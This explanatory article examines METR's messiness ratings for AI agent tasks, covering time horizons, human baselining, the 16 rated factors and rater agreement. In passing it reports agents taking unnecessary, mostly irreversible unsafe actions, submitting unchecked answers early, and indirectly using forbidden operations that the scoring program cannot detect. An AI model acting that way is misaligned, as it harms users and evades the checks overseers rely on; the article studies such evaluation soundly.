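# Messiness ratings for AI agent tasks and how well they predict success

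## Task length, time horizons and why some tasks are called messy

Researchers rate the messiness of the tasks they use to test AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command line, until it submits a result. A rater checks each task against a list of properties that can make it awkward, such as a vague goal, an environment that changes during the work, or mistakes that nobody can undo. The messiness score is the number of these properties the task has. Researchers use the score to capture a kind of difficulty they would miss if they measured only how long a skilled person needs for the task.

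The best-known ratings come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated how long a task an agent can complete. They rated messiness to check whether their estimate would hold for work less tidy than their test tasks, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. This finding depends on how they timed people and on the formula they used to turn those times into a predicted success rate.

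### The tasks and how agents work on them

The study used 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A longer one, which takes people just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the conversion rules from example files. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of about eight hours each, such as turning the small language model GPT-2 into a good chatbot. The other 66 tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are questions that people answer in 1 to 30 seconds, such as which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them so it could also measure early models that fail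 every HCAST task. METR later rated messiness only for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

A scaffold is the software that connects a model to a task. In the simple scaffold METR used for most models, the model writes a Python or Bash command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 handled tools badly in this setup, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes six commands (three that follow the plan and three that ignore it), and scores each command twice before the scaffold executes the best one.

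A program scores the result of each run, usually between 0 and 1. If a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, so every run counts as a success or a failure. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and its success rate on the task is the share of those runs that succeeded.

### Timing people

Human task length is the time that skilled people with no prior context need to complete a task. METR measures it by paying people, called baseliners, to do the tasks. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. They work in the same environment as the agents while METR records their screens. On HCAST tasks, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

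METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For one attempt of an hour and another of four hours, this gives two hours (the square root of one times four), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits the data because the times on a given task are roughly log-normal, so people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half of it. RE-Bench is an exception because its baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. Every RE-Bench task therefore counts as eight hours long, and the baseliners' average score became the threshold for success.

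Leaving out failed attempts matters because baseliners succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many failures had causes that hardly apply to a model. People lacked the expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded them for moving on to a task they were more likely to finish. But some failed because the task was hard, and leaving out those attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues accept this and are less confident in the lengths of the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

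The human completion times also rest on few measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's later collection of 228 tasks, reports that tasks typically have about four human attempts each, and that 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Measured times are even scarcer for long tasks, since METR (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it enlarged the collection in January. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move METR's estimates of what agents can do by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the estimated pace of progress by less than 10%.

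"No prior context" is an important part of the definition. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both outside baseliners and the staff who maintain the code. The baseliners needed 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, which required simple comments across ten Python files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 93, and agents at the time failed all of some 30 runs. That failure is startling if the task is counted as 5 minutes long, but not if it is counted as 93. METR therefore advises readers of its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

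### From length to a predicted success rate

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly fit to yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the human task length, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that METR fits for each agent from its successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the human task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR calls $h$ the agent's time horizon. It measures difficulty in human time, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

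The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on these tasks. Dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts this to about 0.87 for the formula above, which uses natural logarithms.

A hypothetical agent with a 60-minute horizon and this average slope has even odds of success on a 60-minute task. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.82. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the odds are 3.3 to 1 against success, and the predicted success rate is 23%. A task of seven and a half minutes is three halvings shorter, so the odds are 6 to 1 in favour, and the predicted rate is 86%. Because success declines gradually with length, the agent's predicted rate is 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth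 of its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about that size (four to six times) in real agents.

Time horizons are useful only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR does not compute horizons in a domain where more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos fail this test because the length of the video hardly affects whether a model answers correctly. The software tasks pass it comfortably.

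### What length does not explain

Task length passes that test, but other factors could still matter a great deal. Across all three sets, Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of human task length explains about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over models (an R² of about 0.8). Much of this comes from the contrast between very short and very long tasks. One online commenter recalculated the figure for each set from METR's data. Within HCAST, whose tasks take from one minute to 30 hours, length explained about 48% of the variation, or 41% without the tasks whose length was only an estimate. The figure for RE-Bench was close to zero, but that is uninformative because its tasks are all about the same length. The calculation is informal, but it is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' remark that tasks of the same human length differ widely in how difficult they are for models.

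A predicted success rate of 50% for tasks of a given length could mean that an agent has an even chance on each one, or that it always solves half of them and never the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian measured this pattern across 26 AI models. If only length mattered and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one agent on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Something about the particular task, or how well it suits the agent, determines most outcomes before the run begins.

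They also found that difficulty for AI barely changes with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises more or less steadily outside that range. METR's formula fits a straight line through the 2-to-30-minute range as well, so it will tend to misestimate the difficulty of tasks there, whatever their other properties.

Messiness doesn't account for everything that length leaves unexplained. Some of it is error in the human times, since a task will look unusually hard for agents if METR's time for it is too short. Some will reflect which skills a task needs, because models know some subjects far better than others. A longer task may also just repeat the same easy step more often. The commenter who recalculated R² suspected this of the data-conversion task, where extra fields would add to a person's time without making the job much harder for a model.

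### The failed runs that suggested messiness

METR got the idea of messiness from reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later, and sorted them by their main cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
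| Abandoning the task or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 would run the same broken command over and over, which o1 rarely did. In half of its failures, o1 either gave up midway and submitted nonsense or submitted a solution without checking it, often before it had looked at all the relevant code. The samples are small, and because o1 solved more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

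These categories all describe what the agent did wrong, not the task. The idea of messiness came from the researchers' impression, as they read, that agents still struggled where they had no clear feedback or had to look for information themselves. As examples of tasks without clear feedback, Kwa and colleagues give "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", which were among the hardest for models of all the tasks of similar human length. Both ask the agent to guess a hidden function that it can't probe freely. A programmer can usually run some tests and see at once whether code works, but in these two tasks checking is harder, and the agents had difficulty telling whether their answer was right.

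The other weakness appeared even in successful runs. In a task about a programming interface, the instructions told agents that a local file documented it, but they typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error. In a security exercise, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it.

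These observations were made after the fact, and the two tasks could be hard for other reasons. METR also had a reason to follow them up because its tests were less messy than most paid work. A program scores them, nobody else is involved, the environment mostly stays the same, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. If agents do badly without these conditions, time horizons measured on such tasks overstate what agents could do in a job.

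Newer models have much longer time horizons than GPT-4 and o1. Kwa and colleagues put o1's horizon at about 39 minutes. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, it published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

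Newer models still have the difficulty with feedback that METR first noticed in earlier ones. The new measurements include more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. When METR had the models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, which is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear. In 2025, though, METR had only its transcripts and the two hard tasks to go on. To find out whether its impression held across all of HCAST and RE-Bench, it listed 16 properties that a rater could mark as present or absent.

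## Choosing and defining the factors to rate

METR started its list of factors from the ways its tasks differ from the work people do in their jobs. Kwa and colleagues describe five differences, and each is a reason to doubt that agents that succeed on the tasks would also succeed at work.

All the tasks are scored automatically, so solutions must be in a form that a program can read, and agents have fewer open choices and less need for judgment. A program can also accept work that a person would reject. METR later studied SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in open-source software, and found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automatic checks. According to a review of METR's 2025 paper, the rejected solutions violated conventions, broke unrelated code or did not really fix the bug. Such tests also overstate models' abilities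 because companies train models on automatically scored tasks. According to METR (2026), avoiding this would require writing more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

None of the tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents. Such interaction would probably make a task harder, because the agent would have to predict what others will do and coordinate with them in real time. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Few can be failed through a single mistake, the way one blunder can lose a game of chess. METR avoided such tasks partly to make human completion times cheaper to collect. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it, whereas real surroundings often change on their own.

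METR turned these five differences into factors and added others. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to be representative of the ways real tasks might be systematically harder than METR's, and relevant to how well agents perform. They made both judgments in advance, and the second reflects what they thought the models of the time did badly. Some of the added factors match weaknesses they had seen in transcripts.

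### Origin and novelty

The factor "real life source" applies to a task that comes from a real problem or represents a complete real-world task, as long as nobody has deliberately made it smaller and easier. A rater who is unsure marks the factor if the task more likely than not represents real work. Among the tasks in HCAST, fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, would probably qualify, and making a three-by-three crossword would not. Most factors on the list describe a particular difficulty, but this one stands in for whatever complications real work brings, and an easy real task gets the same mark as a hard one.

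"Novel situation" applies if an unusual constraint or property causes much of a task's difficulty, and the task would be much easier or more routine without it. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to build a text-prediction model from a limited set of operations that excludes division and exponentiation. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a co-author of METR's study, describes another possible example. The agent must find two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. Experts have published attacks on the ordinary version, but the agent has to know which attack is suitable and adapt it to the altered one.

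### Limited resources, resets and irreversible mistakes

A task is "resource limited" if it requires a consumable resource that the agent cannot easily replenish, and using that resource wisely matters more for success than managing the usual limits on time, computation and cost. METR's examples are a limited number of queries to a program that checks answers, and a permanent count of guesses that lowers the agent's score. The ordinary usage limit on every run does not count, because otherwise every task would qualify.

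A task is "not easily resettable" if the agent would have difficulty returning the parts of the environment that matter for success to their starting state. The agent may use the history of its own actions to retrace its steps, but the reset must not depend on planning ahead. Suppose an agent edits the only copy of a database. The task is easily resettable if the agent can undo each edit from its record of commands, but not if it would need a backup made beforehand. Raters ignore very obvious blunders, such as deleting the whole environment.

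The factor for irreversible mistakes is the only one with numerical thresholds. The rater imagines someone at the 20th percentile of ability among people with a background in the field but no prior context on the task. The factor applies if that person is more than 20% likely to make a mistake in the first half of their working time that permanently lowers the score they could achieve. A task in which an account locks after three wrong passwords might qualify if such a person would often use up the attempts early on.

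Counting only mistakes made in the first half of a task excludes a common way to fail. Kwa and colleagues say that few tasks punish single mistakes, except that an agent can ruin an HCAST run by submitting an answer too early. HCAST tasks share this risk, but it does not count toward their rating because people usually submit at the end.

METR's definition also covers only mistakes that affect the agent's score. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a study of agent failures in several kinds of work, reports 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters were irreversible, and none was necessary for the task. An agent that deletes a user's unrelated files can still produce a correct answer, so that risk would not make a task messier by METR's definition. Leaving it out is reasonable for predicting success, but it means a low messiness rating does not show that a task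 is safe to delegate.

### Changing environments and unclear causes

"Dynamic environment" applies if the agent has to interact with surroundings that change, even when it does nothing, in ways that matter for success. The changes need only last for a significant part of the task. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of agents in simulated environments where time passes, includes requests to buy an item as soon as it becomes available, so the agent has to notice an event it did not cause and act promptly.

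Changes can also be accidental. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists unstable servers, unexpected pop-ups and databases whose structure changes among the causes of failure. An agent may reason correctly and still fail because something it observed earlier is no longer true. Longer tasks leave more time for such changes, so this factor is likely to be more common in them.

METR's "difficult counterfactuals" factor applies if, in significant parts of the task, the agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions or something else caused an effect. METR's example is a task to speed up a system of many connected computers, where the instructions do not mention that the system sometimes slows down and fails. If the system fails just after the agent makes a change, the cause may be the change, a rise in demand or chance. A programmer can face a similar problem with a single program, because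 code added to record what the program is doing sometimes alters its behaviour.

### Scoring and checking

Four factors concern how METR scores a task and whether the agent can tell how it is doing. "Not purely automatic scoring" applies if a program does not fully determine the result. In METR's format for writing tasks, the scoring program can return no score, leaving a person to score the task using written instructions. The factor also applies if the task has rules that the program does not check. In the RE-Bench task that restricts the agent to certain operations, models sometimes use forbidden ones indirectly, which the program cannot detect. METR's detailed conditions for this factor are muddled, since two of the three describe fully automatic scoring, the opposite of what the factor should record. Raters have to go by the main question, which is clear.

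"Implicit generalizability required" applies if an agent could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless for the task's evident purpose. METR's example is a task to train a good small model that meets stated accuracy targets. A model that takes a minute to produce each token (a word or part of a word) could meet those targets, but nobody would want it. The rater marks the factor only if the scoring program or a human reviewer checks for this kind of failure. Toy tasks with no real purpose do not count.

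"Non explicit scoring description" applies when the agent is unsure what to do because the instructions omit some of the constraints on which it will be scored or hide significant information about the scoring. For example, an agent might have to make a program both fast and small without knowing how much each counts. The factor does not apply to a request for the number of days in March 2022, which also has no scoring description, because the agent has no doubt about what to do.

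"No provided verification mechanisms" applies if the task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score during the run, and checking would take a non-trivial amount of work. A programming task that comes with tests does not qualify. Neither does factoring a large number, because the agent can check its answer by multiplying the factors.

Later evidence suggests that the lack of a check is one of the most important properties on the list. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* compares agents that write software with agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. The software agents overlooked their own errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because failed tests and error messages exposed the errors. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, which the study attributes to poorer feedback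 from their environment. The two kinds of work differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, but it suggests that noticing an error helps little if the agent cannot confirm the fix.

### Other agents and coordination

A rater marks "Is suboptimal behavior exploited" if the agent competes against other agents or programs that will take advantage of its weaknesses, or of weaknesses in what it produces. Because programs count, the factor can apply to METR's tasks even though none of them involves another autonomous agent. In five of the study's tasks, the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary.

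"Real-time coordination" applies if the agent has to coordinate with other agents or services as events happen, or manage several processes at once. Waiting for one model to finish training does not count, but supervising several training runs in parallel does. Tasks that depend only on timing are harder to classify. For example, one request in *Gaia2* is to send a person the same message every 30 seconds for five minutes. The agent must act on time, but nobody has to respond and nothing else needs to change.

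### Self-modification and information

"Self modification required" covers tasks in which the agent must change part of itself or the code through which it acts, make itself a new tool, or create data that could be used for one of these purposes. A short program that the agent writes for its own use can count, as can data for retraining itself. In two RE-Bench tasks, the agent improves GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. Since these are not the agent's own model, the tasks would not count unless the agent also had to change itself.

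"Self improvement required" is stricter. The agent must permanently improve itself across a wide range of tasks, for example by writing training data that makes it a better agent in general. Writing training data that helps with only one narrow task counts as self-modification. Neither property is common in ordinary office work, but both are relevant to METR's concerns. Rein told Filan that METR's biggest worry is that AI systems will take over much of the work of improving AI and that progress will accelerate rapidly.

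"Information seeking required" applies if the agent has to gather information that nobody would expect it to know in advance, such as how an unfamiliar system responds to different inputs. A strict rater might apply this only to investigations, while a generous one could apply it to almost any task that involves reading existing code or data, since the agent cannot know the contents before reading them.

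### Where vague instructions fit

Kwa and colleagues' first example of messy work is tasks that are "under-specified or poorly scoped", but none of METR's 16 factors has that name. A task is underspecified when information needed to do it as intended is missing or unclear. The effects fall mainly under the factors for implicit requirements and unstated scoring rules. If the agent can find the missing facts by investigating, the factor for information seeking may apply instead.

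Some gaps do not fit well under any of these headings. *Gaia2* includes a request to book a ride that omits the pickup point. A rater could call this an unstated scoring constraint, but that stretches the definition, and the obvious solution is to ask the user. METR's agents work alone, so they cannot ask. METR also made sure that a person had completed every task at least once from the instructions provided, which excludes tasks that are impossible without further information.

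*LHAW* (2026) separates missing information into gaps in the goal, constraints, inputs and context, while *AM-Bench* (2026) uses goal, constraint and context. METR's list does not make these distinctions, so two equally vague tasks can receive different marks if one is vague about its purpose and the other about its scoring, and readers cannot tell from the total score how vague a task is.

### Yes-or-no marks or a graded scale

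METR's raters record only whether each factor is present. This makes the rating simple and the total easy to calculate, but it discards information. For example, an environment that changes once at a critical moment gets the same mark as one that changes constantly. Most of the definitions also depend on words such as "significant", "difficult" and "non-trivial", so raters have to decide how much is enough to count a factor as present.

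Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took the other approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They replaced an earlier scheme, which recorded only whether a task needed each of a set of abilities, with 18 scales, each with six levels from 0 to 5 or more. They described every level and gave three examples of each, 324 in total, which took far more preparation than METR's list needed. METR could not simply have adopted these scales, because they concern questions for language models, not long tasks for agents.

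Graded scales also let a researcher compare a task's demands with a model's abilities one by one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Adding up the numbers would give the model 9 and the question 5, making the question look easy. METR's total has the same weakness, because an agent that cannot work without feedback may fail a task with that one factor and succeed on another with three factors that hardly affect it.

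A graded scale would still require judgment, and nobody has shown that it would improve METR's ratings. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* does support the idea. It marked METR's tasks on about 25 mostly yes-or-no factors and found little connection with agents' success. It suggests that yes-or-no marks may have been too crude, but also lists several other possible reasons.

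### Difficulties that count more than once

Each of the 16 factors adds one point, but the factors overlap, and some definitions nearly imply others. An agent that uses up a resource it cannot replace cannot easily return to the starting state. The same is usually true after a mistake that permanently lowers the achievable score. A self-improvement task is nearly always a self-modification task too. The hypothetical tasks below show how one feature can add several points.

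| Feature of the task | Factors that a rater could mark |
|---|---|
| The agent may query a hidden function only ten times | Resource limited; not easily resettable; irreversible mistakes |
| A reviewer checks that a trained model is fast enough, which the instructions do not mention | Implicit generalizability; non-explicit scoring; not purely automatic scoring |
| An opponent attacks the agent's program while the agent is still working | Weaknesses exploited; dynamic environment |
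| The agent must write training data that makes it better at most tasks | Self-modification; self-improvement |

The hidden function case is important because it resembles "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", the two unusually hard tasks that Kwa and colleagues singled out. Tasks like these could get a high messiness score largely because of one restriction.

On METR's list, a difficulty gets extra weight when the researchers happened to divide it into several factors, whether or not it is serious enough to justify that weight. Three factors cover limited resources, resets and irreversible mistakes, while only one covers the ability to check an answer. The review of METR's 2025 paper argues that the most important question about a long task is whether there is a reliable way to test the answer. If that is right, the total gives this property too little weight.

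Rein told Filan about a more extreme view, held by a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because all of them have algorithmic scoring and instructions that tell the agent what to do. In real work, much of the difficulty lies in finding out what to do. Giving every factor equal marks cannot represent this view, because a task with a clear goal and an automatic score can still get points for a changing environment, an adversary or a novel constraint.

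Researchers can look for overlap by checking how often factors occur together. Zhou and colleagues did this for their scales and found moderate correlations, which they take as a sign that the scales measure related but distinct things. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests that several properties may matter for agents and may be correlated in complicated ways. If so, the total score may still be useful, but it will be hard to tell how much any single factor contributes.

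### What the list leaves out

The most serious omission is context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, people who maintain a program may guess the cause of a bug because they have seen similar ones, and may know whether their organisation would prefer a quick repair or a thorough one. The information-seeking factor covers facts that an agent can look up during the task, but not unwritten habits and priorities. METR (2026) lists messiness, the need for context and poorly defined goals as separate ways in which its tests differ from real work.

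METR designed its tasks to require little context, partly because its baseliners had none. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that this is the wrong remedy, because it removes something real programmers rely on. It favors tasks with as much context as an ordinary software job, and baseliners who are familiar with that context. A context factor would have added little to METR's own analysis, since nearly every task would have lacked it and it could not have explained why some tasks were harder than others. Leaving context off the list matters when someone uses the list to judge a task from an actual workplace.

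The same applies to visual interfaces. None of METR's tasks requires a mouse, and agents can complete all the HCAST tasks by typing commands. METR later found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. So a task can score low on messiness and still be very hard for an agent.

The factors also leave out the need for very high reliability. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks require it and that their collection has too few of them, because measuring success rates of 98% or 99% takes a great many tasks with almost no scoring errors. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that stricter reliability requirements can shrink a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold. Reliability would be awkward to add as a yes-or-no factor, though, because it describes how often an agent must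 succeed, while most of the other factors describe what makes a single attempt difficult.

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects that the list gives little weight to dealing with people, such as working with a colleague or negotiating with a supplier. The real-time coordination factor covers some of this work, but not an email exchange over several days. The post also doubts that any of the tasks takes place in an open-ended setting such as the public internet or a large company's internal network. Some HCAST tasks do use the public internet, to look up facts on Wikipedia, but searching one well-organised website is much easier than finding out which of a company's documents are still correct.

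Other people can also make real work easier, but the list has no factors for that. The review of METR's paper points out that models whose solutions the maintainers rejected might have succeeded after some back-and-forth, as human contributors often do, but METR's agents get no chance to revise their work after feedback. Because every factor on the list is a potential difficulty, the total reflects only the ways real work might be harder than a test.

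These omissions weaken Witkin's argument in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have made models' poor results on the messier half of its tasks the main finding. Witkin treats that half as the more realistic one, but the score is only a rough measure of realism. "Real life source" is the only factor that directly records whether a task comes from real work or represents it, and it is worth one point. An invented puzzle with a hidden function, ten queries and no way to check the answer could score higher than an ordinary bug that a programmer was paid to fix.

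## Rating tasks, adding up the score and checking that raters agree

METR had two internal contractors and one researcher mark each of the 16 factors on its list as present or absent for the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. It then added up the marks to get each task's messiness score.

Kwa and colleagues report that METR's tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. Messier tasks tend to take people longer, and very few short tasks have a high score.

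The range is probably so wide because "write a good research paper" describes many different jobs. A mathematician working alone may have no scarce resource to manage and nobody to coordinate with. A laboratory team with a few expensive samples has both problems and can ruin a sample in the first week. Two people who rate the same short description may imagine different tasks and so give different scores, however carefully they apply the definitions.

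An average score of 3.2 means that the raters marked about one factor in five as present. Over 104 tasks, that is about 330 marks, or about 21 tasks per factor on average. The marks can't have been spread evenly, because few tasks involve a limited resource, for example, and some factors probably apply to only a handful of tasks.

Kwa and colleagues do not say whether all three raters rated every task, or how differing marks were combined. The method of combining marks can change a score a great deal. Suppose all three raters mark the same three factors on a task, two raters mark another two, and four more factors get one mark each. The score is 3 if a factor counts only when all three raters mark it, 5 if two raters are enough, and 9 if one is enough. Averaging the three raters' totals gives 5.7.

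### Scoring one task

In an invented example task, an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. The agent gets the shop's code and two weeks of server logs and must find and fix the cause. It can send trial payments through a test version of the payment company's service, which accepts only 20. About one trial in ten produces the fault, and the code has no tests for it.

When the agent submits its fix, a program replays several hundred orders and checks that nobody paid twice for the same order. It also checks that customers who deliberately order an item twice still pay for both, a requirement the instructions do not mention. The fault comes from a real shop, and the task's author removed the code unrelated to payments.

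| Factor | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real life source | Doubtful | The fault is real, but cutting the code may have made the task smaller and easier |
| Resource limited | Present | An agent that wastes its 20 trials may never see the fault |
| Not easily resettable | Present | The agent cannot get used trials back |
| Irreversible mistakes | Doubtful | A weaker programmer might use up the trials early, but could still find the cause by reading the code |
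| Dynamic environment | Absent | Nothing changes unless the agent acts |
| Difficult counterfactuals | Doubtful | A successful trial may mean that the fix works or that the fault did not occur this time |
| Not purely automatic scoring | Absent | A program decides the result |
| Implicit generalizability | Present | Blocking all repeat orders would stop double charges but ruin the shop, and the program checks for this |
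| Non-explicit scoring | Doubtful | The instructions omit the rule about repeat orders, but a good programmer might take it for granted |
| Weaknesses exploited | Absent | The agent has no opponent |
| No verification provided | Doubtful | The agent has no tests, but the trial payments are a partial check |
| Real-time coordination | Absent | The agent works alone on one thing at a time |
| Self-modification | Absent | The agent needs no new tools |
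| Self-improvement | Absent | The agent does not have to change itself |
| Information seeking | Present | The agent has to investigate the logs and the payment service |
| Novel situation | Doubtful | The limit on trials causes much of the difficulty, but programmers often meet such limits |

Four factors are clearly present and six absent. The other six depend on the rater, so the score could be anything from 4 to 10, and no task in METR's collection scores as high as 10. The example is deliberately awkward, and most real test tasks would probably leave fewer marks in doubt. But the doubts are ordinary. Both raters know that the agent has 20 trials, and they disagree about whether those trials count as a way to check the answer.

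Two raters could also reach the same total while disagreeing on individual factors. If each marks three of the doubtful factors as present, with no overlap, both report a score of 7 but disagree on six of the 16 factors. Comparing only the totals would miss this disagreement.

### What an equal-weight sum assumes

Because every factor adds one point, a score of 3 can come from 560 different combinations of factors. A task with a changing environment, an adversary and a serious risk of irreversible mistakes gets the same score as a routine job from real life that needs some research and has one odd constraint.

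Adding up the marks also assumes that each factor makes the same difference whatever else is true of the task. In the payment task, the limit on trials and the agent's lack of good tests would each hardly matter without the other, but together they leave the agent with no easy way to find out whether its fix works. The total still adds one point for each, as if they were unrelated.

Researchers could instead estimate a weight for each factor from agents' results. With METR's data this would be unreliable, because a factor that applies to only three tasks would get a weight that mostly reflects whatever else those tasks have in common. Researchers would also have to test the weights on new tasks, since weights fitted to one set of results nearly always match that set well. Equal weights avoid both problems because researchers can set them without looking at the results. Experts could assign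 weights by judgment, but the score would then depend on opinion in the weights as well as in the marks.

Sub-scores are a cheaper improvement. One way to group METR's factors, with the ranges for the payment task, is:

| Group | Factors | Payment task |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the agent cannot undo | Limited resources, resets, irreversible mistakes | 2 to 3 of 3 |
| Scoring and feedback | Automatic scoring, implicit requirements, unstated scoring, verification | 1 to 3 of 4 |
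| Surroundings | Dynamic environment, unclear causes, adversaries, real-time coordination | 0 to 1 of 4 |
| Changes to the agent itself | Self-modification, self-improvement | 0 of 2 |
| Origin and novelty | Real life source, information seeking, novel situation | 1 to 3 of 3 |

These sub-scores show that the task's messiness comes from lost chances and perhaps poor feedback, and hardly at all from its surroundings. Researchers could also count each group only once, so that a single restriction doesn't add three points. Someone still has to decide which factors belong together, and another researcher might group them differently.

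Factors that depend on each other can be combined with a rule. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* counts a task as solvable by gradual improvement only if all three of these conditions hold: the agent can easily check at least a good approximation of its score, it is unlikely to have to throw away a partly working solution, and the scoring is fine enough to register small gains.

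METR's *Research Update* (2025) reviewed 15 code changes that an agent had written for two open-source projects and checked each for five kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or inadequate tests. A change counted as finished only if it had no faults, and all 15 had at least three. The rule suits code review, since a project will refuse a change for one serious fault. It would be too coarse for measuring messiness, because it would put a task with one mark for messiness in the same class as a task with eight.

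Researchers can also skip the total and compare each factor with agents' success separately. This shows which factors matter, but testing 16 of them makes false positives more likely. If none made any difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The total needs only one test, so it is worth calculating even if the sub-scores turn out to be more informative.

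### Subjectivity and METR's missing agreement figure

All of these methods rely on the raters' marks. Rein told Filan that subjectivity is the biggest challenge for messiness and many similar measures, because people have very different ideas of what makes a task messy. He gave the example of the colleague who would call none of METR's tasks messy.

The colleague's view is more about what messiness means than about any particular mark. He could mark all 16 factors exactly as the other raters did and still regard every task as clean. Perfect agreement on the factors would show that another team using the same list would get similar scores, which is necessary for any later use of the scores. It would not show whether the total measures messiness.

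Counting the actions that a task requires is one way to avoid subjective ratings. Rein finds this count intuitively appealing but said it is difficult to turn into a usable measure. METR has done some analysis of it without learning much, and Rein told Filan that he had become more pessimistic about it. Messiness ratings will probably still depend on judgment.

Kwa and colleagues give no number for how closely their three raters agreed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of their study, links to public code for reproducing its figures. The later version offers code and data for only some of its figures. METR also links to its analysis code and raw data from its results page, where it mentions that agents did worse on messier tasks but does not mention the ratings. Even a complete list of messiness scores would not be enough to calculate agreement, which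 requires each rater's separate marks for the same tasks.

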